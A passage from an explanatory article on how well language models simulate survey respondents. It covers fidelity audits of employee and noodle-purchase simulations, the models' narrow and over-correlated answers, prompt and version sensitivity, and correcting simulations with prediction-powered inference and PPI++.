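The audit's result changed when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) rescored everything against only the 100 employees whom the models had simulated. They did this in their October follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, because the reference group of 263 employees included the people on whom they had fitted the copula.

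| | Score against all 263 employees | Score against the 100 simulated employees |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 | |
| Second sample of 100 real people | | 0.79 |
| Copula fitted to other employees | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Best of 47 language models | 0.81 | 0.84 |

On the fairer comparison, the best model and seven others beat both the copula and the second human sample. Ranking first among 47 noisy scores is partly luck, but the overall score clearly doesn't separate the best models from people. The component that measures the distribution of answers does, since the second human sample scored 0.99 on it and no language model scored above 0.90.

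### One property at a time

The noodle study illustrates why an accurate average isn't enough. Each of the 52 shoppers saw 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free third pack, and said how many packs they would buy. Moon and colleagues compared ten models with the shoppers by measuring both the error in the average number of packs and the distance between the whole distributions. That distance is how many packs the simulated purchases would have to shift, on average, to match the real ones.

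| Prediction | Error in the average | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys exactly the human average for that promotion | 0 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the model with the best averages | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the best distributions | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| All the human answers pooled, ignoring the promotion | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The first row matches every average exactly, yet it is further from the real purchases than most of the models because it includes nobody who buys one pack or ten. A shop that used it to set a limit per customer could not tell how many people the limit would affect. The pooled human answers were better than every model on both measures. They had an advantage because they came from the same 52 people, and ignoring the promotions added little error because the promotions changed purchases only modestly.

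The models did worse still on whether people would buy noodles at all. Four predicted a purchase every time, so their predictions couldn't show which promotions worked. Their average error was only 4.8 percentage points, because people nearly always did buy. But several models clearly beat the pooled answers at predicting which brand people chose. Their prompts included each shopper's stated brand preferences, which must have helped.

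The Lithuanian audit covers most of the other properties. The table gives medians across the models.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers about engagement at work, relative to people | 1 | 0.47 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Difference between managers and other employees, in standard deviations | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Strength of the link from attitudes through engagement to performance | 0.16 | 0.42 |
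| Retest consistency (from 0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The models' answers had less than half the spread of people's answers, and their opinions were too strongly correlated, but the gap between managers and other employees was about right. This is an exception to the exaggerated group differences in political surveys, and a good reason to calculate the stereotyping index for each new topic instead of assuming it will be high. The match may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because their figure comes from changing only the person's role in the profile, while real managers also differ from other employees in age and education.

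The link in the fourth row is a chain in which people who welcome change at work are more engaged, and more engaged people rate their own performance higher. Nearly all the models reproduced its direction, but they typically made it more than twice as strong. The researchers also tested seven chains that the human data did not support, and four of them appeared in the pooled simulated answers. A researcher looking for new relationships in the simulated data would therefore find some that exist only in the simulation.

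Retest consistency is necessary for measuring change, but it says nothing about accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most consistent models, at 0.93, and had the lowest overall fidelity score of the 37. (The human figure comes from earlier published studies, since the Lithuanian employees answered only once.)

Another test looks for any difference between real and simulated respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained classifiers to tell them apart and reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen simulated respondent a higher score for being simulated than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The median across the 37 models was 0.992, and the lowest was 0.966. The classifiers couldn't distinguish the copula's simulated respondents from real ones.

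An AUC near 1 means that a classifier can reliably tell simulated respondents from people, but the difference between them may not matter for a given study. With 68 answers per person, a classifier might be able to separate the two groups just by how often they chose an end of the scale, which people did for 27% of their answers and the models for about 5%. That gap would ruin an estimate of how many employees are furious, but it might not affect a comparison between managers and everyone else.

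### Other prompts and other models

A result that holds for only one prompt may be an accident of the wording. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the questionnaire in English instead of Lithuanian, with the same employee profiles, the average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 when they ran the same version twice. In the noodle study, the model's answers were closer to people's when the persona was presented as labeled fields than when the same facts were written in sentences. Asking the model to reason before answering made its answers less like people's.

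Fidelity needs to be checked again when a newer model is used. The follow-up compared successive releases in ten product lines, and the newest release scored lower than its predecessor in eight. In five, the drop was larger than chance would explain. Claude Opus went from 0.79 for version 4.7 to 0.74 for 4.8 and 0.61 for 5.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol came last of all 47 models. Much of the drop for Claude Opus comes from the strength of a single chain, which is a noisy measure with 100 people, and model size also changed in three of the ten lines. The data are weak evidence that models are getting worse at simulating people, but they give a company no reason to assume that an upgrade will improve its simulation. Li and colleagues also found that newer and larger models did not reliably do better.

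Using several models is more useful for showing how much the answers vary than for producing a combined answer. Averaging all 37 models' answers for each employee gave a fidelity score of 0.56, lower than any single model's, because averaging removed most differences between people.

Including a statement with a known answer also helps. People mostly disagreed with "I usually resist new ideas", giving it an average of 1.86 out of 5. One model, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave it 3.86 and answered most negative statements as if they were positive. The same check can catch researchers' errors. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė originally scored 13 negative statements in one direction for people and in the other for the models, and had to correct their published results.

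### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

If a check finds an error, the human answers that revealed it can also correct it. The method is called prediction-powered inference. The researcher simulates a large population, interviews a small random sample of real people, and simulates those same people too. Then

corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer),

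where the second average covers only the people who have both answers.

Suppose the city simulates 10,000 residents and 62% support the tram. The city also interviews 200 real residents, and their support is 9 percentage points lower than that of their simulated counterparts. The corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that more simulated answers don't remove a model's bias, so simulating another 100,000 residents would not have fixed the error.

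The correction removes the bias on average, but it can add noise. For each person, the difference between the human and the simulated answer is −1, 0 or 1. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 0.6/√200, or about 4.2 percentage points. The 200 human answers alone have a standard deviation of √(0.53 × 0.47), or about 0.5, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. In that case, the city would have gotten a more precise estimate by using only the human answers.

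The differences are this large when the simulated and real answers correlate at about 0.26. This is a realistic case, since the digital twins in the Columbia mega-study averaged a correlation of about 0.20.

An extension called PPI++ guards against the problem by giving the simulation a weight, *w*:

corrected estimate = *w* × average simulated answer + average of (human answer − *w* × simulated answer).

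A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human answers. The best weight is roughly the covariance between the human and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated answers, and the researcher can estimate it from the 200 pairs. For the city, it is about 0.27. If the simulated sample is very large, the standard error becomes that of the human sample multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the human and simulated answers.

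| Correlation between simulated and real answers | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, best weight | Size of an ordinary survey with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 points | 3.5 points | 200 people |
| 0.26 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 214 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 392 |

A weak simulation can no longer do much harm, but it doesn't do much good either. At a correlation of 0.26, all the work of simulating the city is worth 14 extra interviews. (Because the researcher has to estimate the weight, the real gain is slightly smaller.)

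*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to the 1980s and 1990s, when survey statisticians began combining samples with predictions from other data. According to *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), sociologists who apply it to language models call it a "mixed subjects design". The same paper points out that the basic version assumes the interviewed people and the larger group come from the same population. If most of the 200 residents who agree to an interview are tram enthusiasts, the correction will skew the estimate toward their views.

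The method also needs human answers to every question it corrects, and a correction for the whole city may be wrong for a single neighborhood. If only 20 of the 200 people live there, an estimate from their answers alone has a standard error of about 11 points.

### Pilot studies and measurement

Researchers disagree about what simulations are good for without such a correction. Anthis and colleagues argue that they are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one. Their best evidence is a test on 70 experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. They also name five problems that researchers would have to solve before wider use: too little diversity, bias, excessive agreeableness, "alienness" (reaching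 the right answer by a process unlike a person's), and poor generalization to questions and populations that nobody has studied well.

Recht agrees that language models are excellent at prediction, and he mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which the models forecast the results of randomized trials with surprising accuracy. But he objects to calling this measurement. He thinks a measurement must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, and he sees no reason to think that digital twins are more than a convincing illusion. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* takes a similar position.

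The two views conflict less than they seem to, since a pilot study doesn't have to measure anything. It is harder to know whether a model that predicted past results will also predict the next one. This is Anthis and colleagues' problem of generalization, and no test on old questions can settle it. Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem because people answer each new question and the simulation only adds precision. This addresses most of Recht's objection, but it still requires a real survey.

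Simulations suit some pilot-testing tasks better than others. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) uses simulated answers to test a questionnaire on disaster preparedness before it goes to real people. The simulation can point to ambiguous wording or to groups that will be too small to compare, and the simulated answers never enter the final data. Another goal in the paper is to find questions that everyone answers alike. This is riskier because a model whose answers vary too little can make a good question look useless.

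For the same reason, simulations are a poor way to plan the size of an experiment, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend using a copula instead. They consider a simulation good enough to show the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but their own results make this advice doubtful. The models got the direction right when an effect existed, but they also produced effects that people didn't show. A simulated effect is therefore a reason to run a study and only weak evidence of what it will find.

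### What researchers should disclose

Readers can judge a simulation only if they know how the researchers made it. A useful report states which results come from simulated people, which model and version produced them, and when. It also includes the full prompt and settings, describes the human sample, and gives the result of each test separately, with its margin of error.

Researchers should also use one fixed method to turn the model's output into answers, and report it. The follow-up audit tested Jev 1.13, a model that returns a probability for each point on a scale instead of a written answer. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rounded its average prediction to the nearest point, its fidelity score was 0.68, which would have placed it 27th among the 47 text-writing models. When they used the same probabilities but took the most probable answer, its score was 0.79, which would have placed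 it fifth.
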